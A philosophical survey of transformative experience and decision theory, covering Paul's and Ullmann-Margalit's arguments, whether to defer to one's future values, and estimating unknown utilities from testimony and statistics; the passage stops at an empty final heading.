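# Transformative experience and deference to the values one will hold afterwards

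## Experiences that change what a person values

People deciding whether to have a first child usually try to imagine life as a parent and compare it with life without children. In philosophy, becoming a parent is now the standard example of a transformative experience. Such an experience teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and also changes her core preferences or values. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave the term this meaning in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Edna Ullmann-Margalit, also a philosopher, had written in 2006 about "big decisions", her term for irreversible choices that alter the chooser's core beliefs and desires. Both thought such a choice leaves a person without a settled standpoint from which to compare her options.

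People who become parents are changed by an experience they could not fully imagine beforehand. Guides for prospective parents advise their readers to ask whether a baby would enhance an already happy life, or how they see themselves in five or ten years. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that answering these questions requires knowledge no childless person has. Nothing in a person's past is similar enough to meeting her own newborn, with the exhaustion and hormonal changes that both parents undergo, for her to predict what it will be like. Looking after a niece may teach her how to hold a baby or change a diaper, but not how it feels to have her own child. Since she does not know how parenthood will feel, she also cannot tell which emotions and desires it will produce in her. She might feel elation, or she might go through postnatal depression. She might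 care less about her career, and Paul wonders whether she will still love her cat just as much.

A person can sometimes see clearly in advance how an experience might change their values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes spending a decade undecided about whether to adopt a child. He would now dislike having less time for his friends. But he has watched friends and colleagues become parents, and some of them came to value time with their new child more than time with friends, without liking their friends any less. He expects that this might well happen to him, but he does not know whether to choose by the values he has now or by the ones he would acquire.

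Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person learns from it what something is like and could not have learned this any other way. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes a person's core preferences or values. A transformative experience, in the strict sense, is both.

Whether an experience meets the definition depends on who has it. Paul accepts that some people become parents without their values changing much. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Transformative Experience* describes an exchange in which the philosopher Elizabeth Harman objected that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replied that such a person may know what it is like, in which case the transformative experience came earlier, while caring for the sibling. The reply is fair, but it makes the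 size of the problem depend on how many people don't know what being a parent is like, and Harman's point was that there are fewer of them than Paul supposes.

### A fruit, a job and a vampire

Durian is a Southeast Asian fruit that some people call the king of fruits and others cannot bear to have near them. One description compares eating it to having vanilla ice cream beside a sewer. A newcomer cannot learn from such descriptions how durian will taste to her. Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, a talk from the same year as the book, imagines a traveller in Thailand choosing between durian and ripe pineapple for breakfast. The traveller likes pineapple but has never tasted durian, so she cannot choose by asking which taste she prefers. Durian is therefore epistemically transformative, but the stakes are tiny. She can flip a coin, or try the fruit for the sake of trying it,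 and if she hates it she has lost one breakfast. Eating it will not change what she cares about.

The idea that some knowledge requires experience predates Paul's work. In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Frank Jackson (1986) imagined Mary, who learns every physical fact in a black-and-white room and still learns something when she first sees red. He used the case to argue against physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical. In *What Experience Teaches*, David Lewis (1988) argued that a person in Mary's position gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience, but learns no new fact. Paul does not need to settle that dispute, because on either account, before leaving the room, Mary lacks something she would want when deciding whether to go.

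A person's values can also change through experiences she can imagine beforehand. In an example of Pettigrew's, Aneri has two job offers, one to train as a police officer and one to work in conservation for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and would suit her current values, while police work would frustrate her. But people tend to take on values that fit their jobs, and Aneri expects that police training would make her value conformity more. With those new values, she would fit police work very slightly better than she now fits conservation. She would face the same problem even if she knew exactly what police work feels like.

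Paul's best-known case combines the two parts. A person has a single chance to become a vampire. In the version from the 2014 talk, the vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals, so that moral worries do not get in the way. All of the person's friends and relatives have already become vampires. They say that it is fabulous and that she should certainly do it, but when she asks for details, they answer that a mere human cannot understand. She does not know what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would permanently change what she cares about. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, adds that Dracula's kiss may have twisted the friends' desires. If so, their enthusiasm is an effect of the kiss and poor evidence that the life is a good one.

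Nobody will face this choice, but Paul claims that ordinary life contains choices with the same structure. Her examples include joining the military and emigrating to a country with a very different culture. In another example, a man who was born deaf and has built much of his life around the Deaf community is deciding whether to have a cochlear implant.

### Where the calculation breaks down

To see what exactly goes wrong in such cases, it helps to have the standard account of rational choice in view. Decision theorists describe a chooser with two kinds of number. A *credence* is her degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 for none to 1 for certainty. A *utility* is a number for how much she values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability:

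EU(option) = sum over the possible states of the world of [credence that this state would obtain if she took the option × utility of the option in that state]

On the standard account she should take the option whose expected utility is highest.

In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew describes a chooser who is offered a bet on a coin toss. Heads wins a piece of toast, and tails loses £1. Suppose the toast comes with marmalade, which she knows well and values at 3. She values losing the pound at −1 and turning down the bet at 0, and her credence in heads is 0.5. The expected utility of betting is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1, which is more than 0, so she should bet.

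If the toast instead comes with Vegemite, a salty Australian yeast spread that she has never tasted, the expected utility of betting becomes 0.5 × *u* − 0.5, where *u* is the utility of eating Vegemite. She should bet if *u* is greater than 1, but she has no idea whether it is. The formula gives no answer without a value for *u*, which she lacks. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as her uncertainty about the coin, which her credence of 0.5 accounts for. Philosophers disagree about whether she may use an estimate of *u*. The problem matters little for toast, but Paul points out that the value of what parenthood is like might be high or low enough to outweigh every other consideration, so a prospective parent can hardly leave it out and decide based on the rest.

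A change of values poses a different problem for the calculation, because it can give a person two sets of utilities that favour opposite choices. Pettigrew simplifies the adoption case by removing all uncertainty: a woman who chooses to adopt will adopt, and she knows how her values would change. With only one possible state of the world, the expected utility of each option is just its utility. Suppose that by her present values, which put friends first, adopting scores 4 and not adopting scores 7. By the values she would have as a parent, adopting scores 9 and not adopting scores 3. She knows all of these utilities, but her present values favour not adopting and a parent's values favour adopting. She won't be able to tell afterwards which choice was right, because she will be glad of whichever she made, judging it by a parent's values if she adopts and by her present values if she does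 not.

The higher score of 9 favors adopting only if a 9 by a parent's values and a 7 by her present values lie on one scale. Whether anyone can compare utilities across such a change is a hard question, and these numbers cannot settle it because they were made up to show the conflict.

The missing utility and the rival utilities are independent problems. In her talk, Paul describes a woman who thinks of herself as essentially child-free and has no desire for children. Paul supposes that all the research indicated, and all the woman's friends agreed, that once she became a parent she would rate that life far above her present one. That evidence would give her a rough estimate of the missing utility. She would still have to decide whether a rating she would give only after parenthood had changed her should count against what she wants now.

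### Deferring to someone better placed

Counting that later rating as her own would be a kind of *deference*: setting one's present opinion or valuation to match that of someone taken to be better placed. Most people do this every day about matters of fact. Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses the example of a weather forecaster. If her probability for rain is 60%, his becomes 60% as well. More generally, for any number *x*:

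my credence in rain, given that the forecaster's credence in rain is *x*, equals *x*

When Elga defers to a weather forecaster, he trusts both her information, which includes all of his and more, and her judgment, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. If she is plainly drunk, she may draw the wrong conclusions from excellent data. If Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds, she lacks information that he has, and her 5% chance of rain is too low. He should then adopt the credence she would have if someone told her about the seeding. Complete deference is rare even with a good forecaster. If she announced that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, Elga would conclude that she had gone crazy.

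The better-placed person can be one's future self. Once a woman has read tomorrow's forecast, she will know more about the weather than she does now. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, a rule about matching present credences to future ones, builds on this idea. To do the same with values, the woman in the adoption case would treat adopting as already worth 9, the value she will give it as a parent, even though it is worth 4 by her present values. Should a person defer now to values she will hold only after the change?

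Deferring to one's later values has some merit, because the parent has lived the life in question and the childless woman has not, so the parent seems better informed. But the experience has also changed how she weighs what she knows, which strains the comparison with the forecaster. Others can check a forecaster's record against whether it rained, but people disagree about whether there is anything comparable for a person's values to be right about. A sober listener can also tell that a forecaster is drunk, while someone who suspects that her future values will be the product of a distortion, as the vampires' may be, has only her present values to judge them by. Even if she decides to trust her later self, she still has to decide which one, since she will have a parent's values if she adopts but not if she declines. Some philosophers nonetheless favour deference, and others would have her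 stand by the values she has. Intermediate proposals combine the values of different times or look at how the change comes about.

The same question arises for artificial intelligence. Some proposals would have AI systems act on the values people would reach after long reflection, instead of on what people want today, and AI systems might carry out or guide much of that reflection. Endorsing such a process in advance means agreeing that powerful systems should act on values one does not hold and cannot yet assess.

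## The view that such choices cannot be made by comparing values

A woman who asks whether to defer to her later values assumes that she can compare her options once she has decided which values to use. Ullmann-Margalit and Paul both doubt this. They think standard decision theory cannot settle her choice, though they disagree about why.

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s that she later reworked as *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit compares decision theory to Newtonian physics. Newton's laws hold for middle-sized objects, but physicists need other theories for the very small and the very large. She suggests that decision theory likewise suits ordinary, middle-sized decisions and may fail for very small and very large ones.

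### Opting, converting and drifting

Every choice changes people a little, but the big decisions Ullmann-Margalit has in mind make a sharp break in a person's core beliefs and desires. She leaves out unchosen upheavals, such as an accident or a military draft, and decisions that mainly affect other people, such as a judge's decision to impose a death sentence. Going back after a big decision may require too great a sacrifice. It may also make no sense, because the person has changed. Ullmann-Margalit writes that such a person can wish she were her old self just as she can wish she were a Rothschild.

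A person is *opting* if she makes such a decision knowingly, believing that she has a real choice between at least two options and that her choice is irrevocable and will change her at her core. The option she rejects also stays on her mind, and she may measure the success of her life against it. Ullmann-Margalit's examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person who could become either a concert pianist or a nuclear physicist.

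Ullmann-Margalit offers the examples tentatively, because an observer can't easily tell opting from *converting*. Converts know that their lives are about to change but feel they have no choice, and they come to see their earlier lives as wrong or wicked. She suspects that the Apostles, who left their families to follow Jesus, were converting. Gustav Mahler became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career, which may have been closer to opting.

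A person who is *drifting* knows she is making decisions but doesn't notice that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described people locked into a marriage or career by a series of small commitments, without ever making a definite decision about it.

Only opting fully raises the problem of rational choice. A convert sees no alternatives to compare, and a drifter compares only the options for her next small step. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find opting so hard to face that they sometimes treat the decision as an ordinary one, or let one option grow in their minds until it seems inevitable.

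### The man who feared becoming boring

Suppose that someone makes a big decision exactly as the standard account requires, on good evidence and with consistent beliefs and desires. Some time later her core beliefs and desires are different, and what it is rational for her to do then depends on the new ones. Ullmann-Margalit calls the beliefs and desires that determine what is rational for a person her *rationality base*, and a big decision replaces one base with another.

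Decision theorists can already handle many changes of mind. When a person sees dark clouds, she raises her credence in rain and adjusts her other credences to fit. Anyone who knew her old credences and what she had seen could calculate the new ones. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that a big decision changes a person's rationality base, which is how she comes to assign credences and utilities in the first place, including what she notices and what she treats as evidence. She likens this to a gestalt switch, in which someone looking at a picture comes to see the background as the figure. The person may still maximise expected utility afterwards, but she could not have worked out her new rationality base beforehand and had only her old one to choose with. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem 2020) quotes a passage from the 2006 essay in which Ullmann-Margalit calls opting "a gamble on one's future self".

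In a note in *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit retells a story she heard about a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child and became boring in just the way he had feared, but he was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person preferred not to have New Person's preferences. New Person has those preferences and seems to approve of himself for having them. She asks whether he opted rightly, and answers only with further questions about who is asking, who is answering and on whose behalf.

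She means that the father's personality has changed, not that he is literally someone else, and she prefers to speak of "personality identity" where the philosopher Derek Parfit spoke of personal identity. The father correctly predicted, at least in outline, what sort of person he would become, but he lacked a standard that both Old Person and New Person would accept. The example is therefore better support for her claim that the two bases can conflict than for her claim that the new one is unknowable.

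### Picking one's deepest values

In small decisions, people often have no reason to take one thing over another, as when someone takes a candy from a bowl of identical ones. In their 1977 paper, Ullmann-Margalit and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser called this *picking* and kept the word "choosing" for selection based on reasons. People can also pick when the stakes are high. In another of the paper's cases, which Ben-Menahem recounts, a person must open one of two doors that look alike, and a treasure lies behind one of them. It matters a great deal which door she opens, but she has no information about which one hides the treasure, so it is rational for her to open either at random.

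They suggested that people may also pick what makes them who they are. Ullmann-Margalit argues for this in the 2006 essay. A person can justify taking a job by what she values, and can perhaps justify some of those values by more basic ones. When she reaches her most basic standards, she has nothing else to appeal to. She cannot give a moral reason for being moral at all without assuming what she is trying to justify. Ullmann-Margalit concludes that people adopt their fundamental standards of morality, logic and rationality "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons".

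The extension strains the idea of picking, because the candies are interchangeable to the person taking one, whereas someone hesitating over parenthood is rarely indifferent. The two doors are a better model, since the options differ enormously and the chooser cannot tell which is better. But she wants the treasure both before and after she opens a door, while Old Person and New Person disagree about what counts as treasure.

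Ben-Menahem accepts that people often make big decisions without enough reasoning, but she rejects the claim that they could not do otherwise. That claim treats a person's convictions as a deductive system whose axioms nobody can question from inside it, and she thinks convictions have no such structure. People who became disillusioned with communism or with life on a kibbutz usually began by seeing where it had led and disliking the result, and then came to doubt the principles behind it. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can have reasons for revising basic values. It is less helpful to someone facing a big decision, because the disillusioned were reasoning from results they had already seen.

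### Smaller steps

Ullmann-Margalit does not conclude that people who opt are irrational. She points out that a person can be irrational about something only if there was a rational way of going about it, and there may not be one. She also distinguishes three senses of "rational": optimal, reasonable and merely not mad. Her argument concerns optimal choice. She leaves open whether a person can opt reasonably, but suggests a way to try.

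The advice is to turn the big decision into several ordinary, reversible ones. A couple might live together before deciding to marry. An academic offered a chair in a country she has never visited might first negotiate a term's teaching there, and then a year's stay with her family. By the time she decides about the chair, she probably won't see it as a big decision any more, because she will have had a foretaste of the life and of the person she would be in it.

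Ullmann-Margalit admits that this isn't always possible. Nobody can try being a parent for a few months and then stop. The method also looks a lot like drifting, since small steps led people into the marriages and careers that Janis and Mann described. Someone who follows Ullmann-Margalit's advice at least knows where the steps may lead and can still go back. But being able to go back is only useful to someone who might still want to. If a year abroad has already changed the academic's values a little, the academic will not judge the trial by quite the same values that led to it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry *Transformative Experience* raises the related question of whether each step could be rational when the leap would not be. Ullmann-Margalit's advice makes mistakes less harmful, which is a good reason to follow it, but gradual change can still leave a person with values that she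 would once have rejected.

### Paul's argument

Paul accepts the decision theorist's standard and argues that the chooser lacks a number that it requires. In *Transformative Experience* she sets aside morality, virtue and objective value. She considers a person who decides by *subjective value*, meaning the value of living through an outcome, which includes more than pleasure and pain. Paul thinks that this is how people in Western cultures commonly approach major personal decisions. Her argument can be put in seven steps:

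1. The chooser wants to decide by comparing the subjective values of her options.
2. To do this rationally, she must assign those values, and her credences, on sufficient evidence.
3. The subjective value of an outcome depends on what it would be like for her, so she must know what it would be like before she can assign the value.
4. She cannot know what an epistemically transformative experience is like until she has had it.
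5. She therefore cannot assign a subjective value to an outcome that includes the experience, and cannot compare it with her other options.
6. The experience may also change the preferences with which she does the valuing. Since she does not know what it is like, she cannot predict how they will change.
7. She therefore cannot rationally choose to have the experience, or to avoid it, by comparing subjective values.

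The conclusion also applies to saying no, and Paul holds that a person who stays childless because of how she imagines parenthood has not chosen rationally either. But the conclusion covers only people who decide by imagining what the experience would be like. Paul agrees that someone who refuses to become a vampire because she thinks vampirism is immoral can be rational.

Step 3 is the easiest to dispute. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds two ideas of subjective value in Paul's account. On one, an experience is valuable to a person because she will care about how it feels. Then she only needs to know that she will like it, and she might find evidence of that without knowing what it is like. At other times Paul writes as if the intensity of an experience adds to its value, however the person responds to it. This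 would make step 3 easier to defend, but it is an odd view of value. As Bykvist remarks, even wine connoisseurs don't think that the best wine is the one with the most intense acidity, sweetness and tannins.

Paul (2022), in *At the Still Point of the Turning World*, gives a reason to think that people cannot evaluate an experience without knowing what it will be like. She describes Karl Marlantes, an American Marine who shot a teenage North Vietnamese soldier in battle. He felt intense pleasure at the time, but years later the boy's face still haunted him. Veterans can tell a recruit that battle will be awful. Paul argues that the recruit can know this and still not know *how* it will be awful, and so cannot evaluate what it will do to him. Marlantes's pleasure makes this convincing, since few recruits would have guessed it from the word "awful". But a recruit might not need to know how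 battle will be awful in order to choose, because knowing that it would be awful enough might give him enough reason to stay at home.

### Why other people's reports are not enough for Paul

A person who cannot imagine parenthood could ask parents about it, or read the research on how happy they are. Paul thinks she should consider this information but not let it determine her decision. One reason is that other people can only say what parenthood was like for them. Paul also thinks that a choice this personal should be *authentic*, meaning that the chooser should assign the values herself, from her own point of view. According to *Who are you?*, the crux of Paul's problem is that a person cannot choose both rationally and authentically, because the authentic choice requires knowledge that only the experience can give her.

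Paul's example is Sally, who has always believed that having a child would make her happy and fulfilled. Sally then decides not to have one, only because the evidence suggests that she can expect greater subjective well-being without one. Paul calls this decision bizarre and says that Sally is giving up her autonomy for the sake of rationality.

Bykvist, reviewing *Transformative Experience*, does not see what Sally has given up. She wanted a child because she thought having one would make her happy, and she has learned that it probably won't. She is using evidence to pursue her own aim. He agrees that it would be strange if Sally had no view about children and stayed childless just because a social scientist told her to. In that case, however, she would be handing control of her life to someone else.

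Bykvist is right about Sally as Paul describes her. Relying on other people for a prediction does not make a choice inauthentic if the aim is one's own. Paul's worry has more force when the chooser also has to take the aim from others. If the woman in Paul's talk who has no wish for children became a parent because parents rate their lives highly, she would be acting on a valuation that she does not share and cannot reconstruct from her own point of view. Telling her that the valuation will one day be hers would not help much, because for now she has to take it on trust, as she would a stranger's.

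Many people seem to share Paul's concern. The encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience* describes an experiment in which Oktar and Lombrozo (2022) asked people to imagine choosing between two romantic partners. One was the better match according to a method that participants were told to assume was accurate, while the other was someone they felt a connection with. Participants strongly favoured the partner they felt drawn to, and they saw the choice as involving authenticity. This is evidence that people value authenticity in such decisions, but it doesn't show how much expected happiness they ought to give up for it.

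### Choosing for the sake of finding out

Paul's own solution is that a person should ask whether she wants to discover what life as a parent would be like and who she would become, rather than whether that life would be good. Paul calls the value of this discovery *revelation*. It does not depend on whether the experience is pleasant. Paul writes that there can be value in suffering and hardship, and that what matters may be the kind of person one becomes in response.

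Paul proposes that the chooser who lacked a utility for eating Vegemite use the utility of finding out how it tastes, which she can judge now by asking how curious she is. If she would rather not find out, she can choose against the experience on the same basis. Either way, she acts on her own preference, so Paul regards the choice as both rational and authentic.

Bykvist thinks this works well for durian, where nothing else is at stake. But someone who said she had become a parent, or joined a war, because she wanted to know how it felt would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed, since the child will have a life of its own and the war may be unjust. *Choosing to be changed* similarly objects that making such a choice only for the sake of revelation leaves out morally relevant reasons and the chooser's practical identity, roughly the roles and commitments by which she understands who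 she is.

Paul has set morality aside, so she could reply, as the encyclopedia entry suggests, that this is a moral objection and would apply just as well to someone who had a child because she expected to enjoy it. But that reply narrows her proposal considerably. Bykvist doubts that many life-changing decisions remain once moral and other objective values are excluded. A prospective parent already knows that a child would depend on her, and she can give weight to this without knowing what parenthood feels like. Revelation might still decide the matter if her other reasons were evenly balanced, but it is hard to believe that it should do more than that when someone else's life is at stake.

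The philosopher Agnes Callard raises a different difficulty about choosing between two new lives. Revelation lets a person compare a new life with her present one, because only the new life offers a discovery. But a young person who could become a pianist or a physicist would make a discovery either way, and according to Callard, Paul has no account of why one revelation should be worth more than another. The young person might choose music because she is more curious about it, but if she is more curious because she expects a musician's life to be richer, she is relying on the kind of projection that Paul says she cannot make. Callard's own theory, which holds that people can aspire to values they grasp only dimly, is meant to avoid this problem.

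The difficulty may also arise when one option seems to be keeping one's current life. Ullmann-Margalit observes that a person who turns down a new life does not quite return to her old one, because the life she rejected stays with her. Someone who decides against having children will learn what it is like to have made that decision, so staying childless may be a revelation too.

### Where the two accounts differ

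Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, says that Ullmann-Margalit's central point is the change of preferences, and that Paul's distinctive point is that nobody can know the value of the outcome in advance. This is mostly right. Suppose a woman knew exactly what parenthood would be like and knew that it would reverse her priorities. She would know the value that Paul's chooser cannot, but Ullmann-Margalit would still find two rationality bases in conflict. Now suppose instead that she could not imagine parenthood, but that it would leave her core beliefs and desires unchanged. Her choice would not be a big decision in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, but the first five steps of Paul's argument would still apply.

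The two views partly overlap, because Ullmann-Margalit also thinks that a person cannot foresee her new rationality base. But she focuses on ignorance of the person who will judge the new life, while Paul starts from ignorance of the life itself. In response, Paul keeps the rule of maximising expected utility and supplies it with a value that the chooser can assess now, whereas Ullmann-Margalit gives up on optimal choice in these cases and tries to make the decision smaller.

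Chang doubts that either of them has found a problem for standard theories of rational choice. She argues against Paul that people can know in advance what most experiences are like, so very few are epistemically transformative in the strict sense. Even if she is right, this would not settle the conflict between Old Person and New Person, since the man who became boring had a fair idea of what was coming.

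Neither argument shows that it is irrational to defer to one's later values. To call the man irrational for having the child, a critic would need a standard that binds both Old Person and New Person, and Ullmann-Margalit argues that there may be none. For the same reason, she gives no special authority to his earlier values, except that he had no others to choose with. He did not want to live by whatever he later came to care about, but if his earlier values had included that wish, he could have deferred to New Person and been rational by Old Person's standards.

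When Paul says that a choice is not rational, she means that the chooser has based it on values for which she lacks sufficient evidence. This does not count against deference as a policy, since nothing in Paul's seven steps makes it unreasonable for a woman to accept the rule of valuing parenthood now as she would value it as a parent. But she cannot apply the rule until she has some idea of that later value, and Paul denies that she can get one by imagining life as a parent. If she estimates it from what other parents report, Paul objects that she has lost authenticity, not that she is irrational. Unless such an estimate is good enough to act on, a woman who defers cannot justify her choice when she makes it.

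## The view that the unknown value can be estimated

Most people would refuse to undergo torture for a couple of dollars, even though they do not know what torture is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, use cases like this against Paul's claim that a person must know what an outcome would be like before she can assign it a value. They argue that to decide, a person only needs an estimate of how good or bad the experience would be, which she can often get from other evidence.

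What an experience is like differs from its value to a person, since two people can value the same experience differently. Jackson's Mary might prefer the taste of sugar to that of salt, while her prison guard prefers salt.

Dougherty and colleagues also argue that Paul's reasoning, if it worked, would apply to nearly every choice. Suppose Mary has left her room and someone asks her on a date. Accepting has a small chance of one day leading to parenthood. If she cannot assign parenthood a utility, she cannot calculate the expected utility of accepting either. Paul has since narrowed her argument to high-stakes choices. That restriction needs a defence, because expected utility cannot be calculated if a possible outcome has no assigned utility, however improbable that outcome is.

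### Testimony, behaviour and similar experiences

In their main example, a funfair near Mary's prison has an attraction called the Mystery Closet. Inside, customers have an experience so rare that almost none of them can have had it before. Thousands have tried it, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would value the experience, so she should go in.

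Testimony is rarely so uniform. If Mary reads that half of the people who eat durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating, she should be 50% confident that she would like it. Whether she should then try it may depend on how she feels about taking risks.

People can also learn the value of an experience by watching someone have it. A dog that bounds along a beach, chases a seagull and wags its tail is plainly having a good time, although no human knows what it is like to be that dog. Similarly, Mary could watch someone with severe depression stop eating, sleeping and seeing friends, and conclude that depression is bad without having experienced it.

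A third kind of evidence comes from similar experiences of one's own. Vegemite is intensely salty and savoury, as are soy sauce, parmesan and anchovies. If foods like these have always revolted Mary, she will probably dislike Vegemite too. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children and doesn't much mind the unpleasant parts has some evidence about how he would value being a parent, even though he doesn't know exactly what it would be like.

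Paul told Dougherty and colleagues that she accepts testimony in cases like the closet and the simple version of the durian case. She worries more about experiences that people value very differently, such as parenthood. Paul argues that a childless woman cannot tell whether she is more like the parents or the child-free people she consults. She adds that a parent who says she is happier than she would have been without her baby may be unable to imagine life without it.

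Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, considers a related source of error. Parents are glad that their children exist, and this is reasonable even if having children made their own lives worse. But they may mistakenly take their gladness as a sign that their lives went better. Harman still thinks it is generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their lives. A prospective parent could allow for the error by discounting what parents tell her, but she would have to guess by how much.

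Dougherty and colleagues concede that evidence about parenthood is often too sparse or too messy to yield a precise credence. They borrow an example from Elga in which a stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Some philosophers think that an onlooker should adopt a range of credences, not a single number, about whether the next object will be toothpaste. Nothing in this example is transformative, so Dougherty and colleagues conclude that transformation is not what makes such estimates hard. This is little comfort to someone deciding whether to have children, but it suggests that she needs better evidence or a way of coping with bad evidence, not a special kind of decision.

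### Treating one's own utility as an uncertain fact

A chooser who has collected such evidence still has to put it into the expected utility formula. Pettigrew proposes a method called *fine-graining*. Decision theorists normally use states of the world to describe things outside the chooser, such as whether an adoption agency will accept her application. In fine-graining, the states also specify how much she would value the outcome, so her ignorance of her own utility becomes ordinary uncertainty about which state is actual.

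Suppose that a woman will certainly become a parent if she tries, and that staying childless is worth 3 to her. She thinks that parenthood would be worth either 10 or −5. In the state where it is worth 10 to her, she knows its utility, because that is how she defined the state. The same is true of the state where it is worth −5. If her evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second, then:

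EU(parenthood) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4

Since 4 is more than 3, she should become a parent. She reaches this answer without imagining parenthood. But parenthood has the higher expected value only if her credence that it would be worth 10 is above 8/15, or about 0.53.

The sizes of the utilities matter as much as the credences. In Pettigrew's example, 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% value it at 3 and 30% value it at −12. Although 70% of parents value parenthood positively, the large negative value for the other 30% brings the expected utility to −0.8, so a survey that only counted satisfied parents would be a poor guide for a prospective parent.

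It is also hard to know what anyone's 10 means. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, points out that utilities have no natural zero or unit. One person's numbers are therefore useless to another unless they can match at least two points on their scales, as the freezing and boiling points of water let people convert Fahrenheit to Celsius. He doubts that such common points exist for utilities. Researchers can instead ask parents to rate their experience from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", but people may understand these words differently, and liking is only part of what makes an outcome valuable. The 10 and −5 in the example are therefore best read as the woman's own rough translation of what parents have told her. People make such translations whenever they act on a friend's recommendation, but hers may be too rough to distinguish values as close as 4 and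 3.

Paul's worry about authenticity applies here too. Pettigrew answers, much as Bykvist does, that the woman consults other people's utilities because they are evidence about her own. She differs from someone who follows society's moral rules because she lacks the courage to follow her own, since that person isn't using the rules to find out what she herself thinks. Dougherty and colleagues suspect that Paul conflates imagining an experience from the inside with aiming to satisfy one's own desires, and they think only the second matters to authenticity.

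### Whether statistics are good enough to act on

The philosopher Sarah Moss agrees with Paul that something is wrong with the woman's credences, but gives a different reason. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), she argues that a credence can be knowledge, just as an ordinary belief can. Two people might both be 60% confident that a coin will land heads, one because he knows how the coin is weighted, and the other because he trusts a normally reliable expert who made the number up without inspecting the coin. Both credences are correct and both people have good reasons for them, but only the first person seems to know that heads is 60% likely. Moss holds that a credence gives a person a reason to act only if it is knowledge.

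Statistics often fall short of this standard. About 0.7% of living people will die within the next year, so someone who has just met Pettigrew might be 0.7% confident that he will. But Pettigrew was a 35-year-old man when he described the case, and his new acquaintance cannot rule out that the death rate is quite different among 35-year-olds or among men. Moss would therefore say that the acquaintance does not know that his chance of dying is 0.7%. Similarly, even if 60% of all parents value parenthood at 10, the figure might be different for adoptive parents, or for parents with as much help from family and friends as the woman considering parenthood would have. These groups are relevant because the stakes are high. If she were choosing between two unfamiliar spreads for her toast, Moss would let her use the figure for people in general.

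Moss allows that the woman may still know something less precise, for instance that her chance of valuing parenthood at 10 is between 0.4 and 0.7. The expected utility of parenthood is 1 at the low end of that range and 5.5 at the high end. Staying childless has an expected utility of 3, which lies between them. Decision theorists disagree about what she may do. On a liberal theory, she may take any option that has the highest expected utility at some point in the range, so both are allowed. A conservative theory requires an option to have the highest expected utility throughout the range, so it allows neither.

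Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, first observes that Moss's objection is no longer about transformative experience. Suppose a treatment cured 98% of the patients in a trial and made the rest much worse. A doctor choosing it for a patient cannot rule out that the patient belongs to a group with worse odds. If the woman may not act on her statistics, the doctor may not act on the trial results either, even though nobody's values are about to change and the doctor is choosing for someone else.

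He then argues that the woman's credence is unjustified, which is a more basic fault than failing to be knowledge. He compares her to someone who sees one of a pair of identical twins in a supermarket and believes it is Craig, while knowing that it could just as well be Charlie. That belief would be unjustified even if it were true. The woman likewise knows that she belongs to groups whose figures might differ from the figure for all parents, and she ignores this when she copies that figure.

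She can correct this fault without ruling out any of those groups. Pettigrew's example is a moderately anxious person who suspects that anxious people value parenthood differently but doesn't know by how much. Using the numbers above, suppose she is 50% confident that 60% of anxious parents value it at 10, as parents in general do, and 50% confident that only 40% of them do. Her credence that she will value it at 10 should then be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The expected utility of parenthood falls from 4 to 2.5, and she should stay childless. Pettigrew's repair answers Moss's objection by including in the calculation the chance that the woman is an exception, which in this case reverses the decision.

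Moss could reply that the repaired credence is justified but still isn't knowledge, because some trait the woman has never thought of may affect how she would value parenthood. Pettigrew thinks this standard is too demanding. Hardly anyone would meet it for the claim that there is at least a 50% chance of rain in the next ten minutes, since hardly anyone knows all the causes of rain. He also doesn't accept that knowledge is always the ideal to aim for. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might do at least as well with a justified belief that rain is at least 90% likely as with knowledge that it is at least 50% likely.

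Pettigrew's argument is stronger. A prospective parent cannot avoid choosing, because staying childless by default is also a choice made without knowledge. But Moss's objection explains why a survey average feels like such a weak basis for having a child. As the example shows, a woman who does not know which groups matter should be much less confident than the average alone would suggest.

It is unclear whether an AI system could find the right group for her. Some bioethicists have proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", which would use a patient's emails, blog posts and social media to predict which treatment she would want if she could not say. Villiger imagines using one for the decision to become a parent. It might take into account how often a person watches videos of babies, but it would also need a generalisation about how people who watch such videos value parenthood,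 so Villiger concludes that the prediction reflects the values of the person's reference class instead of her own. Pettigrew's answer to Paul works here too, since facts about similar people can be evidence about her. It is harder to answer Villiger's doubts about whether the data exist and whether anyone could infer utilities from them.

### Outcomes she cannot yet describe

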